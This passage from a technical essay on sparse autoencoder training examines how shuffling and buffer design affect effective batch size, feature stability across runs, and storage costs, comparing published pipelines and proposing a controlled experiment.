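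A shuffled run and an unshuffled run that share 42% of their latents might differ no more than two shuffled runs with different starting weights. Any test of ordering therefore has to compare the effect of ordering with ordinary variation between runs. Longer training increased the overlap between runs in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, so undertrained runs make that comparison harder.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives four conditions under which training on all the data and on a random fraction of it would eventually find the same features. Both runs must have the same underlying objective, their measured losses must approach it as data grows, training must find the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the numbering of latents. The same reasoning applies to shuffled and unshuffled runs. They can readily meet the first two conditions, but Paulo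 and Belrose's results make it doubtful that SAE training finds a unique best solution.

The features that vary between runs are often the less important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Features that almost never reappeared fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for those that nearly always did. Removing the unstable features hurt reconstruction much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower firing rate.

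Those unstable features also tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. If text order matters, I expect its effects to concentrate among rare latents, where bursts are most severe and the learned features already vary most between runs.

### Latents that die early

Errors can cancel over time only if training can undo them. A latent that stops firing gets no gradient from the main loss (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*; *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). A few misleading batches early in training could stop a latent from firing, and thousands of better batches afterwards might not revive it. Early noise could then permanently reduce the number of working latents.

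That mechanism is plausible, but we shouldn't rely on it too heavily, because dead latents can recover. Simon and colleagues found that latents that are never in the top K may enter it when the latents ranked above them shrink. Latents whose inputs are always negative can also recover as the SAE's bias learns the average activation, though this can be extremely slow. Gao and colleagues saw the number of dead latents spike early and then generally fall when they used AuxK or initialized the encoder weights as a copy of the decoder's.

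A high count of dead latents is weak evidence of poor shuffling, because many latents also die for reasons unrelated to the order of the data. Simon and colleagues traced many of these deaths to activations whose average is large compared with their variation, which leaves some latents unable to fire from the start of training. For AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model, subtracting the average cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, SAEs trained with a shuffle buffer on layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B had 1.6% dead latents on the residual stream and 85% on the attention output. Both SAEs had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32.

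### Gao's argument and the large-batch objection

Real training runs often stop before convergence, so differences in training efficiency affect the finished SAE. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their SAE with 16 million latents to convergence. They also found that the best learning rate for a fixed compute budget was about four times the best one for training to convergence, and a higher learning rate gives noise less opportunity to average out.

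Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said in a list of project ideas that nobody had publicly analysed how important shuffling is. This matters for end-to-end SAEs, which train partly on how their reconstructions affect the language model's output. The later layers need the whole context in its original order, so the activations can't be shuffled in the usual way. Apollo Research asked whether a larger batch and a higher learning rate would make up for this. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had already found such training robust across two seeds, each with different starting weights and data samples, but it had no shuffled version for comparison.

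Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI paper, replied that unshuffled training should eventually converge to the same result as shuffled training if the learning rate and batch size are well tuned. But he thought training without shuffling was probably much less efficient, based on preliminary experiments and intuition.

A sceptic pointed out that Gao's batches held 131,072 tokens in contexts of 64, so an unshuffled batch would contain 2,048 separate blocks of text. The sceptic would be very surprised if training on such a batch were much less efficient than training on 131,072 randomly chosen tokens. Even 64 blocks of 2,048 tokens might do about as well.

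Gao gave an 80% probability that the 2,048 blocks would be substantially less efficient, even with the best settings for each method. A correlated batch acts like a smaller independent one, but the SAE still has to process every activation in it. At the extreme, a batch containing 64 copies of the same data provides no more information than a batch one sixty-fourth the size. Gao added that batches of 131,072 and 4,096 gave roughly the same loss for the same number of tokens, so extra independent data was still helping at the larger batch size.

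The disagreement depends on the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring rapidly diminishing returns. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) estimates it from the ratio of gradient noise to signal, and found values ranging from 20 for a small image autoencoder to over 10 million for other tasks. In its simple model, the number of training steps is proportional to $1+B_{\text{crit}}/B$. Replacing $B$ with the effective batch size gives the cost of not shuffling a batch of 131,072 at $r=0.1$:

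| Critical batch size | Steps relative to shuffling, contexts of 64 | Steps relative to shuffling, contexts of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.1 times | 4 times |
| 20,000 | 1.8 times | 28 times |
| 200,000 | 4.8 times | 125 times |

For contexts of 64, the sceptic is right if the critical batch size is a few thousand, and Gao is right if it is a few hundred thousand. The suggestion about contexts of 2,048 looks much weaker. However, the last column probably overstates the effect of correlation, which fades with distance, so the average $r$ should be lower in long contexts.

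Gao's remark about equal loss per token suggests that the critical batch size is high. The evidence is less clear in the published appendix, according to which batch size substantially affects the loss achievable with a given amount of computation. Large batches also do not remove the problem of bursts. Suppose a feature appears in one of every 10,000 contexts, on 10% of the tokens in that context. With 64-token contexts and batches of 131,072 tokens, the feature would be missing from 81% of unshuffled batches, compared with 27% of fully shuffled ones. Very large SAEs are meant to capture many features at least that rare.

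## How do training pipelines mix activations?

Most pipelines reduce correlation within batches by mixing activations from many texts before forming each batch. They differ mainly in how many activations they mix at once, and storage usually limits that number.

A simple count makes the pipelines comparable. Suppose a script draws a batch of $B$ activations at random from a store of $N$, and each context has $m$ activations in the store. Pick any activation in the batch. Each of the other $B-1$ places holds an activation from the same context with probability $(m-1)/(N-1)$, so the expected number of companions from that context is

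$$c=\frac{(B-1)(m-1)}{N-1}$$

In a batch of whole contexts with no mixing, every activation has $m-1$ companions. With mixing, $c$ replaces $m-1$ in the formula for the effective batch size, giving $B/(1+cr)$.

If the store holds $C$ whole contexts, then $N=Cm$ and $c$ is close to $B/C$. A store of 4,096 contexts therefore gives each activation about one companion in a batch of 4,096, whether the contexts are 128 or 1,024 tokens long, but the longer contexts need eight times as much memory.

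### Shuffling the whole dataset

Bricken and colleagues shuffled all 10 billion of their activations, 250 from each context, before training. With batches of 8,192, the companion count is about 0.0002, so a batch contains, on average, less than one pair of activations from the same context.

Shuffling that much data is hard because it does not fit in one machine's memory. According to *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the data for Anthropic's first SAEs fit on a single GPU. When the data no longer fit, the team generated a random order for the whole dataset and split the output among $K$ jobs. Each job read all the data and wrote only its own share. The shuffle took hours at first and later took days.

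Their replacement works in passes:

1. Each of $N$ jobs reads its own $1/N$ of the data and shuffles it in memory.
2. The job splits the result evenly into $K$ files.
3. The first file from every job, taken together, makes up the first $1/K$ of the final order, the second files make up the next $1/K$, and so on. Each of these piles still needs shuffling.
4. If a pile fits in one machine's memory, a job shuffles it there. Otherwise the pile goes through another pass.

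In Anthropic's example, a job holds 100GB in memory and writes 100 files of 1GB, so each pass makes the piles 100 times smaller. A dataset of 100TB needs three passes. The first leaves 100 piles of 1TB, the second leaves 10,000 piles of 10GB, and the third shuffles those in memory. The jobs read 300TB in total. Under the old method, 1,000 jobs with the same memory would each have read all 100TB, or 100PB in total.

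The two accounts give different sizes for the dataset. The engineering post gives 100 billion data points of 1KB each by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, whereas the paper gives 10 billion activations. The paper's total matches 250 activations from each of 40 million contexts, and the post's 1KB matches 512 neurons at two bytes each. The post may count data that the published SAEs did not use, but neither source explains the difference.

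Anthropic has kept the full shuffle. A 2025 recipe in its Transformer Circuits Thread shuffles the rows of the dataset and uses batches of 32,768, which the team believes is below the critical batch size. In the dispute between Gao and the sceptic, correlated batches would do little harm if the critical batch size were a few thousand. If the team is right, the critical batch size is well above that.

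### Refilling a buffer when it is half empty

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated Anthropic's paper on another one-layer model in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). Nanda trained on 2 billion tokens and did not have the storage to compute and shuffle all the activations in advance. The script filled a buffer with activations, shuffled it and drew batches of 4,096. When the buffer was half empty, it added activations from new prompts and reshuffled.

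The buffer probably held about 1.5 million activations, not the 1.5 million prompts of 128 tokens that the post states. A configuration file that Nanda published for one run specifies 1,572,864 activations, which is 12,288 prompts. At four bytes per number, these take up about 13GB. Activations from 1.5 million prompts would take up about 1.6TB, far more than the memory of the single GPU Nanda used.

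With 12,288 prompts in the buffer, the companion count is 0.33. Anthropic's researchers had advised Nanda to keep activations from the same prompt out of the same batch as far as possible, and the buffer mostly did so. Nanda noted that these activations would still land in nearby batches, which might also be harmful.

Other people soon copied the design. Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 used a buffer of about 500,000 tokens, also refilled at the halfway point. Smékal, in *All of Jakub Smékal's Comments + Replies*, asked why anyone would refill at 50%, and the answer was that the buffer soon contains activations from many different prompts. For a buffer of $2^{19}$ activations (524,288), contexts of 128 tokens and batches of 4,096, the formula gives

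$$c=\frac{4095\times127}{524287}\approx1$$

compared with 127 companions in an unshuffled batch.

The dictionary_learning library from Samuel Marks and colleagues also draws its batches from a buffer. Its example code sets the buffer size to 30,000 contexts, with a comment to adjust the number to the available memory. At that size, each activation in a batch of 4,096 shares its context with about 0.14 others on average, regardless of context length.

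SAELens implements the same mechanism in a function called mixing_buffer, which users can wrap around any source of activations. Its guide applies the function to images as well as text. A vision model divides each image into patches and computes an activation for each patch, so patches from one image are correlated in the same way as tokens from one text.

Keeping half the buffer mixes activations better than emptying it each time. Half of a freshly filled buffer is new, and the contexts in that half are complete. A quarter has survived one round, and its contexts have lost about half their activations. An eighth has survived two rounds and its contexts are down to a quarter, and so on. The average number of companions an activation has left in the buffer is

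$$(m-1)\left(\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac14+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23(m-1)$$

After the first few rounds, then, the companion count is only two-thirds of what the formula gives, or about 0.66 for the GPT-2 buffer.

Tokens from the same context remain fairly close together during training. Half of that buffer supplies 64 batches. A new context of 128 tokens contributes about 64 of them to the next 64 batches, 32 to the 64 batches after that, and so on. At first, each batch contains about one token from the context, so the ten or so batches in Adam's running average of the gradient contain about ten. A larger buffer spreads the tokens further apart, but the SAE still trains on all 128 eventually.

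A buffer also cannot fix a badly ordered corpus, such as one with all its code at the start. A full shuffle removes this ordering, but anyone using a buffer has to randomise the order of the texts first. One example in the SAELens guide does this when it loads the dataset.

### Shuffling in buckets

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues stored activations on disk, as Anthropic did, but shuffled them only within buckets of about a million. An activation can therefore share a batch only with activations from the same group of texts.

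An activation's number of companions, meaning other activations from the same context in its batch, depends on context length. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens. If their training contexts were equally long, a bucket held just under 1,000 contexts, and each activation in a batch of 4,096 had about 4.2 companions. With 128-token contexts, it would have had about 0.5.

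Lieberum and colleagues guessed that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but they did not test this systematically. McDougall and colleagues used the same shuffling method and batch size for Gemma Scope 2.

A bucket is small enough for an ordinary machine to shuffle in memory. A residual-stream activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 four-byte numbers, so a million activations take up about 13GiB. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations in files of 10 to 20GiB each. A machine can shuffle that much without exchanging data with any other machine, whereas Anthropic's method has to bring together files from every job.

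### Training on activations as the model produces them

The sparsify library from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, computes activations during training and never stores them on disk, according to the group's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*. Nanda's script also ran the language model during training, but it held the activations in a buffer before using them. EleutherAI's description doesn't include a buffer or a step that shuffles activations.

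Its examples measure batch size in sequences, not activations. One command trains SAEs on every second layer of Llama 3 8B using eight GPUs, with one sequence of 2,048 tokens per batch and gradients accumulated over eight batches before each update. If each GPU processes its own sequences, every update uses 64 contexts, or 131,072 activations. This is the arrangement of 64 long blocks that the sceptic thought might work about as well as a full shuffle.

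Without a buffer, each activation in that batch appears with 2,047 others from the same text. The effective batch size is about 6,100 if $r=0.01$ and about 640 if $r=0.1$. Randomising the order of the texts would ensure that the 64 texts in a batch were unrelated to one another, but it would not change these numbers, because all the activations from a text would still be in the same batch.

### How the published settings compare

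The settings below come from published runs and library examples, and may differ from the libraries' defaults. The batch size is 8,192 for the full shuffle and 4,096 elsewhere. The last column gives the effective batch size as a share of the actual one, assuming $r=0.1$.

| Pipeline | Activations mixed together | Tokens per context | Companions | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 full shuffle | 10 billion | 250 | 0.0002 | 100% |
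| Buffer in the 2023 replication | 1,572,864 | 128 | 0.33 | 97% |
| Worked GPT-2 buffer | 524,288 | 128 | 1.0 | 91% |
| SAELens tutorial | 262,144 | 256 | 4.0 | 72% |
| Gemma Scope bucket | about 1,000,000 | 1,024 (assumed) | 4.2 | 70% |
| mixing_buffer example | 100,000 | 1,024 | 42 | 19% |
| OpenMOSS example | 16,384 | 1,024 | 256 | 4% |
| No mixing, short contexts | none | 128 | 127 | 7% |
| No mixing, long contexts | none | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1% |

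The *Training SAEs* tutorial uses 256-token contexts, 16 prompts per model batch and 64 batches in the buffer. Multiplying the three gives 262,144 activations for the SAELens row. An example in the library's guide calculates its buffer size this way, but it is an assumption that the tutorial does too.

The first five rows are close to a full shuffle by this measure. At $r = 0.1$, going from a Gemma Scope bucket to a perfect shuffle would raise the effective batch size from about 2,900 to 4,096. The actual gain is probably smaller, because if $r$ is about 0.1 in short contexts, it is likely to be lower here. The half-refilled buffers do a little better than the table shows, because the formula ignores the activations their contexts have already lost.

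The last two library examples mix much less than their users might expect. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders* describes a shuffle across all texts and positions, but its example buffer holds only four batches, or 16 contexts of 1,024 tokens. Each activation therefore shares its batch with about 256 others from the same context, twice as many as in an unshuffled batch of 128-token contexts. The example also runs the model on 32 contexts at a time, so the buffer may briefly hold more than its nominal size, but that would only lower the count to about 128.

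These are demonstration settings, with buffers small enough to run on modest hardware, but people may copy them into real experiments. Users can check the mixing by dividing the batch size by the number of contexts in the buffer. If the result is much above 1, the mixing could be improved.

If memory is limited, the script can keep only some of the activations from each context. With 64 random activations per context, OpenMOSS's example buffer would hold 256 contexts instead of 16, and the companion count would fall from 256 to about 16. But the language model would have to process 16 times as much text to produce the same number of training activations.

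### What storage costs and what it saves

Whether to store activations or recompute them depends largely on how many SAEs will use them. OpenMOSS reports that training an SAE on 800 million tokens from one layer of Pythia-160M takes about 6 hours if the language model runs alongside it, and about 30 minutes from stored activations, which take up 1.2TB. If creating the stored set also takes about 6 hours, storage saves no time on the first SAE, but ten SAEs would take about 11 hours in total instead of 60.

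Storing activations also preserves how well they were mixed. OpenMOSS's example script shuffles the activations through the small buffer before writing them to disk, and the training configuration that reads them back does not shuffle them again. Every SAE trained on that set would therefore get the same poorly mixed batches.

Recomputing activations takes a smaller share of the total compute as the SAE gets larger. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training one takes about six. Reaching a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B therefore takes about 9 billion operations per token. Training an SAE with 16,384 latents on that layer takes about 0.7 billion, so recomputing the activations would take around 13 times as much compute as the training. For an SAE with a million latents, training takes about 45 billion operations per token,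 and recomputing the activations would add about a fifth to that.

Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations because they trained more than 2,000 SAEs, including several levels of sparsity for each layer and site. Storing 8 billion activations for every layer and site of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes, and the whole project used about 20. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They would favour recomputing if disk space were limited, the disks were slow, or they knew the exact training settings in advance.

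Disk speed matters because SAEs train quickly. One of Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs, with 131,072 latents, processed a batch in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. A batch of 4,096 residual-stream activations from Gemma 2 9B takes up 56MiB, so the disks would have to supply about 1.2GiB per second to keep up. Lieberum and colleagues likewise say that training a single SAE on that model requires more than 1GiB per second. Training several SAEs on the same layer multiplies the required speed.

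Each shared server read its own continuous section of the data into a buffer of batches. Several training jobs took batches from that buffer, so one read from disk could serve many SAEs. New batches replaced the oldest ones, and a job that fell behind could get the batches it had missed when the server went through the data again.

As a side effect, jobs running at different speeds did not always receive the same data or receive it in the same order. Two Gemma Scope SAEs that nominally differ only in sparsity may therefore also differ in their training data. Lieberum and colleagues considered this well worth the gain in efficiency, but it makes it harder to attribute small differences between those SAEs to sparsity alone.

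Reading speed limits smaller projects too. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* reports, from rough profiling, that data transfer rather than computation soon limits training from stored activations. Its example run used 300 million GPT-2 activations kept in cloud storage, transferred at about 550MB per second after a roughly tenfold speed-up. At four bytes per number, the activations take up about 920GB and need 28 minutes to transfer, nearly all of the title's 30 minutes.

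Researchers would need much less storage if they could reuse a smaller set of activations, as Koriagin and colleagues propose. Recomputing activations becomes more attractive when one run of the language model provides them for many SAEs. EleutherAI's Llama command, for example, gets activations for 16 layers from each forward pass. Storing 8 billion activations from each of those layers would take about a petabyte, even at two bytes per number. A buffer of half a million activations for each layer would take about 69GB in total.

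Some newer designs train a single dictionary on several layers at once. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct activations from several layers, on four layers of each Gemma 3 model. Each token then takes up four times as much space in the buffer, so memory that holds 4,096 contexts for an ordinary SAE holds 1,024 for a four-layer crosscoder. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, the average number of other tokens that share a given token's context rises from one to four.

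## Does shuffling or ordering change the learned features in practice?

Few experiments address this question directly. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, an early blog post, Arthur Conmy trained SAEs without shuffling the activations and measured how well the SAEs reconstructed them. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, changed only the random order of the activations and measured how many features the SAEs had in common. Neither compared the features of SAEs trained on shuffled activations with those of SAEs trained on unshuffled ones.

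### Conmy's ablation

Conmy wanted to rank five choices in SAE training by importance, using a one-layer language model that Nanda had built. The choices were shuffling the activations, the width of the dictionary, resampling dead latents, the learning rate, and warming up the learning rate gradually at the start and after each resampling. The usual setup drew batches of 4,096 from a shuffled buffer of 524,288 activations, with 128 tokens per context. Conmy expected training to go much worse without shuffling.

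The three SAEs trained without shuffling were all on the Pareto frontier of L0 and loss recovered, meaning that no other SAE in the comparison beat any of them on both measures. They also seemed better than shuffled SAEs that used the best settings Conmy had found for the other four choices.

This is surprising because with $r=0.1$, removing the buffer would cut the effective batch size from about 3,700 to 300. Either $r$ was much lower in this model, or 300 independent activations per step were enough. A low $r$ is plausible, since Conmy expected many latents in two of the sparsest SAEs to respond to single tokens.

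There are good reasons to be cautious about this result, and Conmy gave most of them. Most runs lasted at least 60,000 steps, or about 245 million tokens, but the unshuffled runs stopped earlier. Conmy thought this strengthened the result, if anything, and loss recovered did tend to jump after each resampling. But each resampling also raised L0 for a while, so the comparison depends partly on when each run stopped.

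Conmy stopped mixing tokens from different documents, but the documents themselves were still in random order because the data loader shuffled them by default. Unshuffled training should do the least harm in this case.

In an early test on another model, Conmy could not tell whether shuffling helped or hurt, though the effect looked small either way. Conmy did not recommend dropping shuffling. The gated SAE paper later found that shuffling mattered with longer contexts.

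Conmy's unshuffled SAEs probably did reconstruct activations about as well as the shuffled ones, rather than matching them by luck, because reconstruction quality varies little between runs. Li trained eight SAEs on the same layer with different random seeds, and all eight had an explained variance of 0.891. Conmy's SAEs may vary more because they used an L1 penalty and resampling, and the test set was small.

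Conmy measured only L0 and loss recovered, which don't show whether the shuffled and unshuffled SAEs learned the same features, and acknowledged that these metrics might not reflect how interpretable or useful an SAE is. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations recovered nearly as much loss as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents closely matched a latent in the larger run. With 50 million activations, the share was 29%. Conmy's unshuffled SAEs could therefore have had very different dictionaries from the shuffled ones despite similar results on these metrics.

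### Claims without a published test

Anthropic says it shuffles activations to stop SAEs from learning "spurious, order-dependent patterns", but it published no ablation alongside this claim. An SAE keeps no memory of the previous activation, so order can affect it only through the sequence of weight updates. Without shuffling, if a corpus ends with a long run of legal documents, the last few thousand updates push the weights towards legal text, and the finished SAE will fit that text too closely.

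Anthropic's claim is convincing for a corpus sorted like this but less so for randomly ordered documents, where the last few contexts shift the weights in the same way, though much less.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that a perfect shuffle would be little better than their bucketed one, and invited others to test this. Their guess is about going from good mixing to perfect mixing, whereas Anthropic was explaining why it shuffles at all, so the two claims are compatible.

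Few later ablations exist, and there appears to be no published comparison of shuffled and unshuffled training for transcoders, crosscoders or vision SAEs. Crosscoders would be useful to test because a buffer of a given size holds fewer contexts for them.

### How much SAEs differ between runs

An effect of ordering has to be distinguishable from the variation between runs with different random seeds, which depends heavily on dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained very small SAEs on whole sentences and found that almost all their latents reappeared across runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found much less agreement between runs for wide SAEs than for narrow ones.

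| Source | Number of latents | Share matched between runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

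The studies define a match differently, so the trend within each study is more reliable than the comparison between them. Width also isn't the only cause of lower agreement. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the SAE with 32,768 latents let twice as many latents fire as the narrower SAEs did, and Paulo and Belrose found that this reduces agreement too.

As more SAEs are trained, the number of latents found in only one of them falls slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest counterpart in another SAE responded to fragments of words.

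Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of other runs and stable if it reappears in at least 95%. In their main setup, a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The type of SAE makes a large difference. Here are their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2:

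| SAE | L0 | EV | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52% |

An effect of ordering would be easiest to detect in SAEs with an L1 penalty, such as Conmy's, because few of their features change between runs. If Conmy had compared the SAEs' dictionaries as well as their reconstructions, even a modest effect might have been visible.

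None of the studies that describe their data order varied it. Paulo and Belrose kept the order the same for every run, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) also used identical batches to train five small SAEs on a model of children's stories. These studies therefore measure only the effect of the starting weights.

### What happens when only the order changes

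Li trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32 on two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each run used about 200 million activations. The training script read the text in a fixed order, collected activations in chunks of a million, shuffled each chunk and drew batches of 4,096 from it.

Two of the eight runs started from identical weights and used identical text, differing only in the random shuffle within each chunk. After training, only 30% of the decoder directions in one SAE had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Among the six runs that differed in both starting weights and shuffle, the figure was 20%.

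Changing the shuffle alone removed most of the agreement, and changing the starting weights as well reduced it only slightly further. A threshold of 0.9 is strict, so these percentages would be higher under the 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used. Dead latents don't explain the difference, since no run had more than three at any recorded checkpoint.

The experiment shows that SAE training is sensitive to small changes. Two runs that process the same activations in a different order drift towards different dictionaries, even if neither order is better. Comparing one shuffled SAE with one unshuffled SAE therefore gives almost no evidence about the effect of shuffling, even if both start from the same weights. The experiment doesn't show that shuffling is important, because both runs were equally well shuffled. Each chunk held activations from about 490 sequences, so in both runs an activation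 shared its batch with about eight others from the same sequence.

Li tested only one pair of runs that differed in order alone, and 200 million activations is a short run by current standards. SAEs trained on different orders may agree more after longer training, as SAEs trained from different seeds do.

The two SAEs were also more alike than one would expect from the 30% figure. Li built attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next, and measured how much of one SAE's graph could be rebuilt from the other's. The scores below are the rebuilt shares of the graph's squared size.

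| How latents correspond | Same starting weights, different order | Different starting weights and order |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent pairs with at most one other | 35% | 22% |
| Each latent is a mixture of up to 32 others | 64% | 57% |

Allowing matches to mixtures of latents recovers much of what one-to-one matching misses. The SAEs had evidently learned many of the same directions but divided them among their latents differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same with unstable features.

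Gemma Scope SAEs may resemble each other more than independently trained SAEs would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original collection started from the same random seed, and Li's pair with shared starting weights agreed more than the other runs did.

### Changing the text partway through training

Order can also matter on a much larger scale, when an SAE trains on one kind of text and then another. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 this way, first on pretraining text and then on conversations.

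They report that this made training converge faster and kept L0 more stable than starting from scratch. They also cite earlier DeepMind work, in which moving an SAE from a base model to its chat version typically did not require resampling a large fraction of the latents. They do not count how many latents kept their original meaning or compare the method with training on a mixture of both kinds of text throughout.

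Their closest measurement concerns crosscoders initialized from the weights of SAEs trained on single layers. The average cosine similarity between the crosscoders' decoder directions and their initial values fell during training but stayed fairly high. The training task changed in this case, while the text stayed the same. The average can also stay high even if a minority of latents change completely.

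Even a high similarity for every latent would be hard to interpret, because a latent's direction can stay the same just because it rarely fires on the new data. A latent for polite requests fires constantly in conversations, so it keeps learning and may shift. But a latent for an obscure legal formula almost never fires in them, so it gets almost no gradient and its direction barely changes. It would be counted as preserved even though it does little to represent the new data. A count of preserved latents would also have to check whether each one still fires, and whether it fires on the same things as before.

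The public weights make such a count possible. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for both the base and chat models. The chat SAEs started from the base ones, so researchers can compare each latent directly with its earlier version unless resampling replaced it. For some configurations, the release also includes SAEs with different random seeds. Comparing these would show how much change to expect from an ordinary new run.

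This comparison would still mix two causes, because the chat model computes different activations from the base model even for the same text. To isolate the effect of order, a researcher could keep the language model fixed and train one SAE on pretraining text followed by conversations, another on the reverse order, and two more on both kinds of text mixed together. If the first two SAEs differed more than the two mixed ones did, the order of the stages would be responsible.

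### An experiment that would decide the matter

A good test of shuffling would train SAEs on the same stored activations, presented in three ways: fully shuffled, shuffled through a buffer of ordinary size, and as whole contexts one after another. The documents would be in random order in all three, and each SAE would process every activation once. The test would train five SAEs per method, each with its own starting weights and random order.

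The test would then compare agreement within each method and between methods. Suppose two shuffled SAEs share 42% of their latents on average and two unshuffled ones share 36%. If a shuffled and an unshuffled SAE share about 39%, unshuffled training probably finds the same features, but less reliably. If they share only 30%, less than two SAEs trained the same way, the two methods are learning different features.

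Five runs each with and without shuffling would be enough to detect a clear difference. Ten SAEs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so if shuffling had no effect, the true split would give the largest gap only about 0.8% of the time. More runs would help more than more test data. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* used five seeds and found that the choice of seeds caused about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of test documents.

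Several details would decide whether the result meant anything:

- The researcher should tune the learning rate separately for each method. Otherwise, the comparison might only show which method suits a particular learning rate.
- One extra set of shuffled runs should use smaller batches, with the size chosen to give the same overall gradient noise as unshuffled training. Small batches make learning noisier for every latent, whereas unshuffled text mainly affects latents that fire in bursts. If the small-batch SAEs turn out like the unshuffled ones, noise alone explains the effect.
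- At least one configuration should run twice with the same starting weights and the same order. Any difference between those two SAEs would come from the hardware or software.
- The results should separate latents by how often they fire and how concentrated they are in particular contexts. An overall average could hide a large effect on rare topics.

SAEs with an L1 penalty and a small dictionary learn the most repeatable features, which makes a small effect of shuffling easier to see. But a small dictionary has little room for rare features, which are the most likely to depend on shuffling. The test should therefore also include a wide TopK SAE, even though that would need more runs.

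The experiment should also cover both short and long contexts. Five runs of each of the three methods at both lengths would produce 30 SAEs. OpenMOSS puts the time to train an SAE on 800 million stored activations from Pythia-160M at about half an hour, so at that rate the main runs would take about 15 hours.

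## How many contexts and distinct activations are enough?

An SAE cannot learn a feature that is absent from all of its training activations, whatever their order. The number of activations needed depends on how rare the features of interest are and how many different texts the activations come from.

### The chance of missing a feature

Koriagin and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which activations are independent. If a feature is present in a share $p$ of all activations, a sample of $U$ activations lacks it with probability

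$$(1-p)^U\approx e^{-pU}$$

By this formula, a sample of 20 million activations has a 95% chance of including a feature that occurs once in 6.7 million activations. Koriagin and colleagues warn that real activations are correlated, so the formula gives no guarantee in practice.

Treating activations as independent can be far too optimistic when they are clustered in the same contexts. Suppose a topic comes up in one context in 10,000, and its feature is present on half the tokens there. The feature is then present in one activation in 20,000, so 20 million independent activations would include about 1,000 examples and essentially never miss it. But if the 20 million activations include every token of 1,024-token contexts, they come from only about 19,500 contexts. The chance that none of these covers the topic is $0.9999^{19{,}531}$, or 14%. The chance that exactly one does is another 28%,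 and a latent trained on that one text could easily learn its quirks instead of the topic.

More generally, suppose a feature appears in a share $\pi$ of contexts, on a random share $q$ of the tokens in each. If the script keeps $m$ tokens per context, it misses the feature with probability

$$\Big[1-\pi\big(1-(1-q)^m\big)\Big]^{U/m}$$

With one token per context, this becomes the formula for independent samples with $p=\pi q$. With 64 tokens from each context, the same 20 million activations span 312,500 contexts, of which about 31 cover the topic. The sample still has about 1,000 examples, but the chance of missing the topic is now less than one in a trillion.

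| Contexts that cover the topic | Chance of a miss, 1,024 tokens each | 250 tokens each | 64 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82% | 45% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 92% | 73% |

Spreading the sample over more contexts helps only with features that recur within a context. If a feature appears on a single token in one context in 10,000, the sample misses it about 14% of the time whether it keeps 1,024 or 64 tokens per context, because the 64-token sample covers 16 times as many contexts but keeps only a sixteenth as many tokens from each.

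The contexts also have to come from different documents, because taking sixteen 64-token windows from one article adds contexts but no new topics.

### Anthropic's 2023 advice

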